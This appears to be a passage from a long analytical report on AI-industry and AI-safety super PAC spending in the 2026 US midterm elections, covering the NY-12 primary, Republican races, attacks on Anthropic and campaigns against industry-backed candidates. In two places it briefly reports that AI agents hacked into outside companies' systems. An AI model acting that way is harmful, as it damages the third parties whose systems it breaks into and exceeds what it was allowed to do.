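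Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the network's nonprofit, whose donors are anonymous, and another $3.3 million from Public First PAC, according to Axios.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign, under the legal limits. By early June, Anthropic's staff had made 56 contributions worth $186,000 and Google's had made 30 worth $73,800, according to Transformer. OpenAI's staff had made 21, worth $57,500, although the company's president was helping the effort to defeat Bores.

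### DREAM NYC and the question of coordination

A few weeks before the vote, Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and member of the Kennedy family, suggested on X that bots and fake accounts were working against him on Bores's behalf. Politico investigated and found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores. According to Nguyen, its evidence pointed to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Politico also asked DREAM NYC and Jobs and Democracy whether they were responsible, but Nguyen does not report a reply from either.

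The question was reasonable because all three committees were trying to elect the same person, but it is not evidence against DREAM NYC. Even if a super PAC had run the accounts, it would have broken the ban on coordination only if Bores's campaign had been involved. Nguyen reports that the campaign was careful to avoid even talking about the Anthropic-linked committees.

DREAM NYC had a documented link to Public First's network through its treasurer, Jorge Badillo, who signed both DREAM NYC's pre-primary report and Jobs and Democracy's spending reports. The shared treasurer does not indicate a violation, because treasurers often work for several committees and super PACs may legally plan together. But it makes the two groups look less independent of each other than their names suggest to voters who get a leaflet from one and see a television advertisement from the other.

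### Did the attacks make Bores a contender?

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). In March, a poll for Public First showed Bores in the lead, but Leading the Future's own poll did not (Transformer, *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). On 21 May, an independent Emerson College poll showed him level with his fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher. Bores finished with 35% of the vote.

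The exact path of Bores's rise is uncertain, because Calvin's group campaigns for AI regulation and both March polls came from interested parties, but the rise itself is not in doubt. Several people thought the attacks had caused it. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the industry went after him. Smith had also pointed out, in an article by The Verge (2026), that New York is the most expensive media market in the country and that candidates there would "kill for any bit of air time". The industry was paying to put an obscure assemblyman's name on television, and its attacks gave him a strong message for a Democratic primary, that Trump donors and technology billionaires were trying to stop him. Bores's campaign had not planned to make AI safety its central theme.

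Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake's method fails here because Americans are starting to care intensely about AI, so attacking someone for regulating it advertises a popular position. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that the research firm Blue Rose found AI still ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, even though it had risen faster than any other. Piper may be right that concern about AI is growing, but it may not yet be strong enough to make such attacks backfire. Perhaps more voters were moved by the sight of billionaires ganging up on a local candidate than by AI policy.

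The timing gives this account some support. Bores gained most of his ground before his supporters' heaviest spending. By early June, they had spent $5.5 million and Leading the Future $4.2 million. Over the next three weeks, his supporters spent almost $14 million more and the industry about $4 million. He had been even in the May poll but lost by four points. If advertising alone had lifted him, the last weeks should have been his best. However, candidates who start out unknown often gain support as a campaign goes on, and one poll a month before an election is a rough measure of a candidate's support.

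### Lasher's victory

With about 94% of the city's ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.04%, Bores 35.01% and Schlossberg 10.79%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate and had the support of both Nadler and Hochul, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but with Bloomberg's $10 million included, the money spent against Bores and for Lasher came to $18.2 million, almost as much as the $19.4 million spent for Bores.

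AI companies had not spent heavily on the winner, Lasher, who told them in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and, unlike Bores, he supported a moratorium on data centres. In both of its contested Democratic primaries, Public First's committee had therefore backed the candidate who was less opposed to building data centres. Two races are weak evidence of a pattern, and data centres are not on the network's published agenda. But the network's largest known donor needs many of them, and anyone on the left who already agreed with Allam would have found the second case as suspicious as the first.

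### Who gained from the fight?

On the simplest reading, the industry's spending worked, since it promised to keep Bores out of Congress and he is not going. In Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress dismissed the other side's explanations: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Organizers from Guardrails Alliance, who had supported Bores, also credited the industry with the result, warning Democrats in Common Dreams that its super PACs would "pick off their colleagues one primary at a time".

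A week before the vote, Bores argued in The Nation (2026) that a win would prove to other politicians that "the spending can be withstood", and that they would otherwise understandably avoid the issue. By that standard, his loss was a victory for the industry, though he was asking for votes when he wrote this and had every reason to emphasize the race's importance.

Leading the Future did not act as if it had won, which counts against this reading. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores, and Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. A threat works only if people expect the group to carry it out again, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores,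 because Lasher could be worse for the industry.

Brad Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. He has a point, since the $20 million that Public First reported raising in late June was more than it had spent on Bores. Carson's claim that the network's pressure had also led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future is less certain. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later withdrew a $25 million donation because of a backlash among the company's staff. The attack on Bores may have contributed to that backlash, but employees could have learned what Brockman was funding without Public First.

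Rogelberg offers a third reading, in which neither side got much. Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not say, as Kovacevich put it, that it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, which strengthens the case for this reading. For votes in Congress, it is probably the best of the three, because once the race had narrowed to the author of the RAISE Act and one of its co-sponsors, more than $27 million in spending could make very little difference to policy.

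A cautious legislator might still conclude that it is safe to vote for AI rules but not to write them, which would suit the industry and is roughly the conclusion the Fairshake model is meant to encourage. Bores led on the bill, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Lasher put his name to the same bill, faced no such campaign and won. But that legislator would also have seen Bores go from obscurity to within four points of a seat in Congress, with more than twice as much AI-linked money supporting him as opposing him.

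Carson said he would "welcome another fight like Bores", and in October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote an earlier AI safety bill in California. Leading the Future did not take on another such fight. Most of its spending that autumn went to races that were not close, including $200,000 for a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

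## The Republican side: Defending Our Values

Defending Our Values PAC, Public First's committee for Republican contests, is led by Chris Stewart. It had to find Republicans who would support AI rules even though Trump opposed most of them, whereas Jobs and Democracy PAC could campaign against Trump in Manhattan and Durham. By 1 December 2026, Defending Our Values had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's tracker. About $7 million of that supported eight Republicans, and $838,000 opposed two others.

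### Making AI rules sound conservative

Republican voters were not the main obstacle. In a 2025 Pew Research poll cited by Transformer, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted guardrails. Stewart calls regulation "an 80/20 issue". But respondents to such polls don't have to choose between guardrails and Trump, and a Republican politician who defies the White House has to worry about which one voters would pick.

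Stewart tries not to force that choice. He told Deseret News he was "disappointed" that Trump's office had moved to prevent state regulation, after the administration quashed a Utah proposal to require risk disclosures for new AI models. But he was encouraged by recent executive actions seeking early federal access to new models for testing. He traces his concern to the House Intelligence Committee, which helped approve Project Maven, a programme that brought AI into military intelligence. He says he wants privacy, protection for children and testing of models before release, and a Republican can ask for all three while crediting the president with a start on testing.

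The group's messages to Republicans are mostly about children, China and the authority of the states. The Tennessee advertisement for Marsha Blackburn was about children's safety online, and the Nebraska one for Pete Ricketts was about keeping AI chips from China. Stewart says he is also concerned about workers, but they appear much less in the advertising that reporters have described.

China is the easiest theme to combine with loyalty to Trump, which also makes it the least distinctive. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican committee, ran an advertisement in Texas praising Chris Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". Public First asks for more because it supports export controls, which limit what American chip makers may sell.

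In July 2026, Public First Action announced its $15 million project to support Republicans, which included polling conservatives on their attitudes to AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that more than $7 million went into advertising for lawmakers such as Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. Further advertisements were to support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology, as well as members who had worked to keep preemption of state AI laws out of the defence bill. State authority was the riskier issue, because Trump had endorsed including preemption and the group was thanking Republicans for obstructing him. Stewart directed the message at the industry instead, saying that AI executives call every guardrail an attack on innovation but "Republicans know better".

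In the primaries, the committee relied on Trump's popularity. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* quotes an advertisement in Utah: "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'" This was sensible in a Republican primary, but it gave voters no reason to expect that Maloy would ever disagree with Trump about AI.

The committee also benefited from friendly coverage. A Fox News story, carried as KOTA's *Two House races take center stage* (2026), described the committee as a conservative super PAC that wanted conservatives, "rather than Silicon Valley executives", to shape AI policy. The story did not mention Anthropic, Public First or its sister committee for Democrats. It called the committee's support for Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida its "first campaign investments", although the committee had already spent millions of dollars in Texas, Nebraska and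 Utah.

### The main races

| Candidate | Race | Spending | Record or position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Governor of Tennessee | Issue advertising by the nonprofit, outside the PAC's total | Helped defeat the moratorium; has bills on child safety and a national AI framework |
| Pete Ricketts | Senate, Nebraska | $262,625 | Wants to deny AI chips to foreign adversaries |
| Carlos De La Cruz | House, Texas 35th | $1.49 million | Wants stronger chip controls and better security at AI labs |
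| Alex Mealer | House, Texas 9th | $904,612 | Wants uniform national rules and supports Trump's framework |
| Celeste Maloy | House, Utah 3rd | $998,739 | Acted as a broker between Utah legislators and the White House |

Blackburn had the strongest record on the list. The network's advertisement promoted her bills and did not compare her with John Rose, her main opponent for the Republican nomination. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) described her as the leading Republican candidate in late July, so she probably did not need the network's help.

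By then, a group called the American Exceptional Institute had spent nearly $500,000 in the Nashville area on an advertisement that showed an AI-generated image of Blackburn and accused her of taking money from drug companies. Tennessee law requires advertisers to disclose deepfakes of candidates, and her lawyer demanded that the group stop. The group had also attacked Rose, according to Tennessee Firefly, so Blackburn's position on AI was probably not the reason for the advertisement.

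Helping Blackburn become governor had a drawback for a group that wants a federal law, because the network would lose one of its most useful Republicans in the Senate if she won. But as governor she could defend Tennessee's own AI laws, which would matter most if Congress continued to do nothing.

In Nebraska, Senator Ricketts's record, the advertisement and the network's agenda all matched. Ricketts beat his challengers in the May primary. The committee spent little by its own standards, and an incumbent senator was unlikely to need more.

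The committee spent far more in Texas on two candidates who had no voting record on AI. Before the March primary, it put almost $480,000 into De La Cruz's campaign and about $234,000 into Mealer's. De La Cruz then went to a runoff in May, and the committee roughly tripled its spending on him. It also spent $98,042 against Briscoe Cain, one of Mealer's rivals. Both of its candidates won their nominations.

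De La Cruz's website listed support for AI and crypto development alongside chip controls, data protection and security at AI labs. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform national rules with safeguards that still allowed innovation, and that she looked forward to helping write Trump's AI framework into law. The framework would have Congress override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Four months later, the network was advertising its support for Republicans who had blocked an earlier attempt at preemption. Brad Carson also accepts preemption if the federal safeguards are strong enough, but a minimally burdensome standard is unlikely to meet that condition.

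The Texas Tribune's account describes no disagreement over AI between these two candidates and their Republican rivals. Leading the Future was active in other Texas races. American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober by late February, and accounted for more than three quarters of the AI groups' spending on Texas congressional races by mid-March.

### Maloy against Lyman

In Utah, Defending Our Values spent almost $1 million, nearly $880,000 of it in a single week, to support Representative Celeste Maloy against Phil Lyman, a former state legislator. Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and won his seat after he resigned in 2023. Redistricting had since moved her to a new district.

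After the White House stopped Utah's disclosure proposal, Maloy helped state leaders explain their AI policy to the administration. That made her useful to both, but it does not show how she would vote if they disagreed.

Maloy and Lyman were both concerned about how developers had handled a huge proposed data centre in Box Elder County, and both wanted more openness about such projects. Lyman was not campaigning for looser rules. "I'm not anti data centers, I'm pro-transparency," he told Wieder, adding that he thought the future was "bright with AI". It is hard to infer his views on frontier AI from these comments, but they don't suggest that he would have been much worse for Public First than Maloy.

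Lyman's main complaint was about the money. He presented the endorsement as proof that Maloy was part of Anthropic's effort to shape its own regulation, and said she should have disclosed the committee's help when she spoke in favour of data centres at a debate. Defending Our Values takes no position on data centres. Lyman also told Wieder that Stewart might be "still really controlling that seat". Stewart said the committee had interviewed Maloy like any other candidate. Her campaign replied that it could not coordinate with outside groups. That is true of every candidate and does not answer Lyman's point about influence.

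Maloy won on 23 June, the day Alex Bores lost in Manhattan. CNBC reported that every other candidate the network had backed had also won by the end of June.

### Commitments and relationships

In a comment under Transformer's article on the Public First network's donors, the newsletter One Thousand Means said it wants the group to "change course on many points of its strategy". One of its complaints is that Public First funds Trump-aligned conservatives who have made no real commitment to AI safety, in races against more moderate Republicans.

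The Utah race does not fit the claim about moderates. Lyman had challenged the state's Republican governor from the right in 2024, so the committee was, if anything, protecting the more moderate candidate. The claim about commitments also does not fit Blackburn and Ricketts, who had both worked on AI policy before the network supported them.

The complaint is much stronger in Texas. De La Cruz had at least published positions that overlap with Public First's agenda. Mealer's statement could have come from a candidate backed by Leading the Future, which also wants one national framework and says it accepts guardrails. Both candidates may have told the committee more in private, but voters and other legislators cannot hold candidates to what they said in a private interview.

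Public First said it supported Maloy because she had "worked the issue" and "demonstrated leadership" with Republicans in Congress. There is a broader case for choosing candidates this way. A federal AI law needs Republican votes in the Senate, and a Republican who publicly promises strict rules becomes an easy target for the White House. Someone who has promised nothing but listens to the group may be more useful in negotiating a bill. A pledge made in 2026 also may not cover whatever Congress votes on in 2027 or later.

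However, the Senate argument explains only a small part of the committee's own spending. Ricketts and Kevin Hern, who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma, together accounted for $1.07 million, about 14% of the total. The nonprofit's advertisements for sitting senators fit the argument better. House members could still matter if they were committed enough to dissent, since Republicans had only a slim House majority before the election and a few dissenters could have stopped a preemption bill.

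The spending on Maloy's race makes more sense as a way to keep a familiar ally in Congress than as a way to build a relationship. Stewart already had a relationship with her, and she would presumably have taken his calls without a million-dollar campaign.

The relationship with the newcomers has not produced anything yet. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups were trying "to elect kindred spirits" rather than convert opponents, and that first-term members might have little influence over policy. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thought that candidates notice who spends money on their behalf. Both may be right, in which case Public First has gained some goodwill from people who will have little influence for several years. The value of that goodwill will become clearer when one of them has to vote on an AI bill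 that Trump opposes.

### Innovation Council Action

In March 2026, a group close to the White House announced plans that could make such votes politically riskier. Innovation Council Action intended to spend more than $100 million supporting candidates who favoured deregulation and opposing those who wanted stricter rules, according to *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026). Its founder, Taylor Budowich, was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House until September 2025 and had earlier founded MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump in 2024. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, publicly backed the new group.

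Leading the Future was already spending on the industry's behalf, but it supported Democrats too. Trump's allies were reportedly annoyed that the industry's money was not all going to his agenda, and Budowich's group was meant to reassure them, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. The group is a 501(c)(4), like Public First Action, and does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot confirm that the AI industry is funding it, as the headline suggests. The public will not learn how much of the $100 million it raised until its annual tax return is released, well after the election.

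Popular Information found that the group had published and later removed web pages describing worries about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use as "hoaxes". It also reported that Budowich had directed more than $200,000 into advertising to draw a crowd to Washington on 6 January 2021. Amy Kremer of Humans First, who wants the government to test AI models, helped obtain the permit for that day's rally. Both sides of the Republican argument over AI therefore have leaders whose loyalty to Trump is hard to question.

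Innovation Council Action built a scorecard that ranks legislators by their support for Trump's AI agenda, and plans to use it to decide whom to help or oppose. Budowich promised to support policymakers who stand with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't". Fairshake made a similar threat, but it could threaten Republicans only with advertising. Budowich's group can also imply that the president is displeased, which may frighten Republicans in a primary more than the ad spending does.

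The scorecard grades legislators on their support for Trump's policies, not on who funds their campaign ads. A Republican could therefore benefit from Defending Our Values and still score well by supporting Trump's framework, as Mealer does. A later vote for rules that Public First wants and Trump doesn't would lower that score.

### The autumn campaign against Anthropic

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months before it turned against effective altruism. In June, it barred foreign nationals from using the company's most powerful model. Wieder reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company had to restrict access for all users.

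In September, several leaders of AI companies called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump responded by comparing fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

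Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how officials were using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. On the same day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, made the related charge that Anthropic's allies were backing the organizations that warned about AI.

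A memo then began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The memo said that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". It also discussed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly link any of these to Dario Amodei.

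Some of the connections are real. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded work on AI safety, and *Time* magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Both Amodeis say they do not belong to the movement. The memo also omits that Coefficient Giving reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so the movement's money did not go only to Anthropic. Effective altruism, which few voters have heard of, also cannot explain why Republican governors and bereaved parents opposed the moratorium.

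Defending Our Values is an easy target for this kind of attack because it received about 94% of its money from Public First Action, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. Anthropic's gifts may not pay for election work, but a candidate would struggle to explain that in a debate.

The attacks continued after the election. *Does Anthropic ‘Own the Senate’?* (Becker, 2026), in the conservative outlet RedState, extended the suspicion to national security and chip exports. Chip controls had been the committee's safest subject because Republicans could support them as a way of being tough on China. If conservatives come to see chip controls as Anthropic's policy, Ricketts and others will have to start defending their support for them.

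### What the help costs a Republican

A candidate cannot refuse an independent expenditure and can at most publicly ask the committee to stop. Candidates can therefore accept the help by staying silent, and the political harm depends on whether an opponent can make the connection embarrassing.

Lyman attacked Maloy over the connection and lost. His defeat is weak evidence that the connection was harmless, because Maloy was an incumbent whose advertising featured Trump's praise, and nobody can tell how many votes she lost because of the attack. Trump had also endorsed Marques, as had Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, before the committee's support for Marques became public. Evidently, a candidate could have both the president's support and help from a pro-regulation group, at least in the summer.

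The campaign against Anthropic came too late to test this in most primaries, since Republicans had already chosen nearly all their candidates by mid-September. An opponent who wants to use the connection in 2028 will have much better material than Lyman did. A White House official told Curi and Caputo that officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Republican politicians who hear such things have a reason to avoid a group associated with Anthropic, even if their voters agree with the group about AI.

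Republicans would take a greater risk by voting as the group hopes than by accepting its help. A Republican who takes the committee's help and then supports Trump's framework risks little beyond an awkward question about Anthropic. One who votes for mandatory testing or against preemption could face a low score from Innovation Council Action, a Trump-endorsed opponent and accusations of selling out to Anthropic. Public First would have to promise much more support to offset these risks. It has reduced them by choosing several candidates who already had Trump's approval, but those candidates have the most to lose by defying him.

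## Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together: campaigns against industry-backed candidates

Public First spends most of its election money helping politicians it considers allies. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly try to make siding with the AI industry politically damaging. People from Democratic politics run both groups. In the 2026 general election they opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat, all of whom lost in a very good year for Democrats.

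| Group | Targets | Announced spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow Together | Representatives Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania), Juan Ciscomani (Arizona), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin) and Tom Barrett (Michigan) | $4 million |
| Tomorrow Together | Senators Jon Husted (Ohio) and Roger Marshall (Kansas) | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Aaron Flint (Montana), Jay Feely (Arizona) and Representative Jimmy Gomez (California) | $1.2 million |

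Guardrails Alliance chose its first three targets because Leading the Future supported them. It later added Husted and Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, according to Gage, who calls Guardrails and Tomorrow Together "the punish lane". Tomorrow Together looked for Republicans it could blame for siding with the industry.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June 2026, five days before the Manhattan primary. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Democratic organizers Leah Hunt-Hendrix and Shaunna Thomas founded the group. Thomas, its executive director, previously co-founded and ran the women's rights group UltraViolet.

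Wimbish, who covered the launch for *The American Prospect*, lists the first donors as the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, Movement Voter Project, UltraViolet's political arm, and current and former technology workers. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the group had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. That total covers both the super PAC and Guardrails Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that lobbies against the industry.

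Adam Green, a founding board member of the nonprofit, told Wimbish that the group was mainly trying to turn the industry's spending "from an asset to a liability" rather than match it. His model was the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, in which he said Elon Musk's $30 million in spending drove people to vote against Musk's side.

The method exploits a weakness in the Fairshake model, in which voters see advertisements about health care or immigration without knowing that AI investors paid for them. Guardrails can spend much less than those investors to tell voters who paid. In one of its first two videos, part of a $250,000 campaign for Alex Bores, Guardrails said that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were trying to buy the seat.

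Green thought Public First was badly placed to deliver this message because Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands". Guardrails has a better claim to independence because its known donors are unions, progressive groups and individual employees rather than an AI company. But it still relies partly on people who are paid by the industry it attacks and may own shares in it.

A website in the group's name applies the same method to individual donors. Guardrails Alliance's *Who's behind it* presents Marc Andreessen as "Subject #001" and lists his investments and political gifts. It says Andreessen and his firm have contributed more than $75 million to Leading the Future. Gage, citing FEC records, reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The higher number may include pledges or gifts to the network's nonprofit, but Guardrails Alliance should explain the difference,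 since it asks voters to trace political money.

*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group's first general-election advertisements, on streaming television, YouTube and other websites, opposed Flint, Feely and Gomez. By then, Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, so Guardrails had many candidates to choose from. Flint and Feely were Republicans in competitive districts. Gomez was a Los Angeles Democrat running against Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, so Guardrails could oppose Gomez without helping a Republican.

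### Tomorrow Together

Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy started Tomorrow Together in September 2026. Flaherty ran digital strategy for Joe Biden and later worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Ganapathy was a communications director for Bernie Sanders. They came from opposite wings of the Democratic Party, which had no agreed position on AI. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) described Democrats' ideas as an "assortment of one-off proposals", mostly from the left, that most of their colleagues in Congress had not taken up. In September, Common Dreams (2026) quoted a complaint that candidates avoided the subject "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from the industry's super PACs.

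The founders wanted to show Democrats that they could win votes by taking on technology companies. "It's as much an experiment as it is an ad buy," Flaherty told Politico, as quoted in Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

Their first $4 million paid for ads against four House Republicans in close races. Some warned that chatbots could groom and manipulate children and accused the incumbents of blocking state laws to prevent this. Others mentioned data centres, job losses and "the end of the world". They ended with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours." Catastrophic risk had barely appeared in the public campaign against the 2025 moratorium. David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, now thought politicians who could talk about AI in a "sci-fi register" would benefit enormously.

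The accusation rests on one vote. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that all four had supported the May 2025 budget bill, which included the ten-year ban on state AI laws. That vote is poor evidence of their views on AI, because almost every House Republican voted for the bill, mainly for its tax cuts, and few people had noticed the clause. It would have been fairer to judge the four by what they said about preemption once the clause was widely known.

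In late October the group spent another $2.5 million opposing Husted and Marshall (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). The accusation made against the House members would not have applied to them, because both had voted with nearly all their colleagues to remove the ban.

Tomorrow Together commissioned the firm Workbench Strategy to poll voters in the four House districts. Voters there trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by seven to ten points, to hold AI executives accountable, and they worried more about efforts to block state AI rules than about data centres. Majorities in every district said a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote. Earlier national polls had found Americans unsure which party to trust on AI. The new figures may reflect a real shift, but Tomorrow Together, which paid for the polls, wants Democrats to campaign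 on AI, and people readily say an issue matters when a pollster has just asked about it.

### What the two groups want in law

Both groups are much clearer about what politicians should not do than about what laws they should pass. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* says the group is "not anti-technology" and that its mission is to publish the industry's donor networks, support candidates who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules", and organize workers, parents and advocates. It calls for accountability and a government that represents the public, but it does not name a bill, say which companies a law should cover, choose between disclosure and mandatory testing, or say whether a strong federal law could replace state laws.

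This vagueness helps hold a mixed group of supporters together. The site describes a "big tent" of union members worried about jobs, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives who have long fought corporate power. A professor who wants limits on AI in universities and a researcher who fears losing control of advanced models can both want less industry money in politics, though they might well disagree about which law should come first.

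Tomorrow Together's demands are easiest to infer from its polling and advertising. Its polling found broad support for making data centres cover utility costs, holding AI companies liable for harm and protecting consumers. Its advertisements also defend states' power to regulate. These measures are more concrete than the Guardrails mission, but mostly concern household bills and liability for harm that has already occurred. Public First's agenda, by contrast, includes chip export controls and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks.

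After the election, on 13 November, Tomorrow Together announced a research programme, starting at $1.1 million, on how to talk to voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election, according to the Associated Press report *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026). Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, said that getting this right would be "critical to winning people's votes". She also thought more and worse AI incidents were possible in the next year, and wanted the group to be ready to respond. The research may influence which AI proposals Democratic candidates are willing to defend, although it will not settle what a Democratic AI law should contain.

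### The staff revolt at OpenAI

Leading the Future's worst setback of the autumn came from inside OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had planned to give the super PAC $25 million on top of the $25 million he and his wife had already given. The gifts were personal, but many employees were angry that he was helping fund a campaign against AI regulation.

*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. Brockman told staff at the end of September that he had no plans to make the second gift, which had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). His explanation suggests only that the donations were no longer worth the trouble they caused at work, and is not an admission that they were wrong.

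Several things had contributed to the anger, though nobody has shown how much each mattered. Hashim and Irwin report that Transformer's own articles about the roles of Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added to it. Curi credits Guardrails with helping to rally technology workers. That same summer, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, which made opposition to regulation harder to defend among people who build AI agents.

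Employees had leverage that voters lack, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and an unhappy one can leave for a rival within weeks. A voter who dislikes Brockman's donations can vote against a candidate he helped, but that does not hurt Brockman personally.

The second gift would have exceeded the combined total of the $11.7 million Guardrails had raised and the $6.5 million Tomorrow Together spent. The episode is therefore the clearest example of AI industry money becoming a liability, though for a donor rather than a candidate. It also depended on Brockman being publicly known as a donor, since his staff might never have found out if he had given only to the network's nonprofit.

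In October, Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, was quoted as saying that Conway, another founding donor, regretted giving to the group at all. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated the mistake that had lost Fairshake Conway's support, by courting donors from both parties and then making partisan moves that drove some of them away.

Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of the year, all from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to Axios. It reported no new donations between July and September. Its cash fell from about $51 million in the spring to $31.5 million at the end of June, and its whole network had a little over $20 million left by the end of September.

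The revolt explains only part of this. Brockman announced his decision at the end of the quarter, although pressure from staff may have delayed the gift before then. Andreessen and Horowitz, who do not answer to OpenAI's employees, also gave nothing that quarter. The network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, but donors have little reason to add to an account that already holds $20 million. They may also have been waiting to see what the existing money achieved.

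### The case for punishing candidates

Attacking industry-backed candidates costs much less than defending friendly ones. Tomorrow Together spent an average of about $1.1 million per target on six targets, and Guardrails announced $1.2 million for three. Public First spent $13.2 million defending Bores, more than twice Tomorrow Together's total. Attackers can also choose races where a small sum has a large effect.

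Other politicians also notice an attack more easily than quiet help for a likely winner, which few people outside the campaign will remember. When a candidate loses after weeks of advertisements about AI billionaires, colleagues can see the risk of accepting the industry's support.

Thomas set out a two-part test before the election. Candidates who take AI industry money and "oppose real regulation" had to lose, and people had to see the money as a central reason. Fairshake's threats also depended on people believing that money was a central reason candidates lost. Guardrails wanted to use Fairshake's method against donors like those behind Fairshake.

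The threat works best on candidates who do not yet have the industry's support, because they can still decline to fill in Leading the Future's questionnaire or avoid praising its agenda. In April, Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter asking Gomez and other Democrats endorsed by Leading the Future to disavow the group. Guardrails began advertising against Gomez six months later. Although different organizations were behind the letter and the ads, other Democrats could easily read them as a warning followed by a penalty.

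Some evidence suggests that industry money was already becoming less welcome. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, but this figure combines Leading the Future with Public First, so it doesn't isolate the industry's retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared for their jobs. Guardrails and Tomorrow Together can claim only limited credit, because neither had advertised in a general-election race before October. Both were probably taking advantage of existing hostility.

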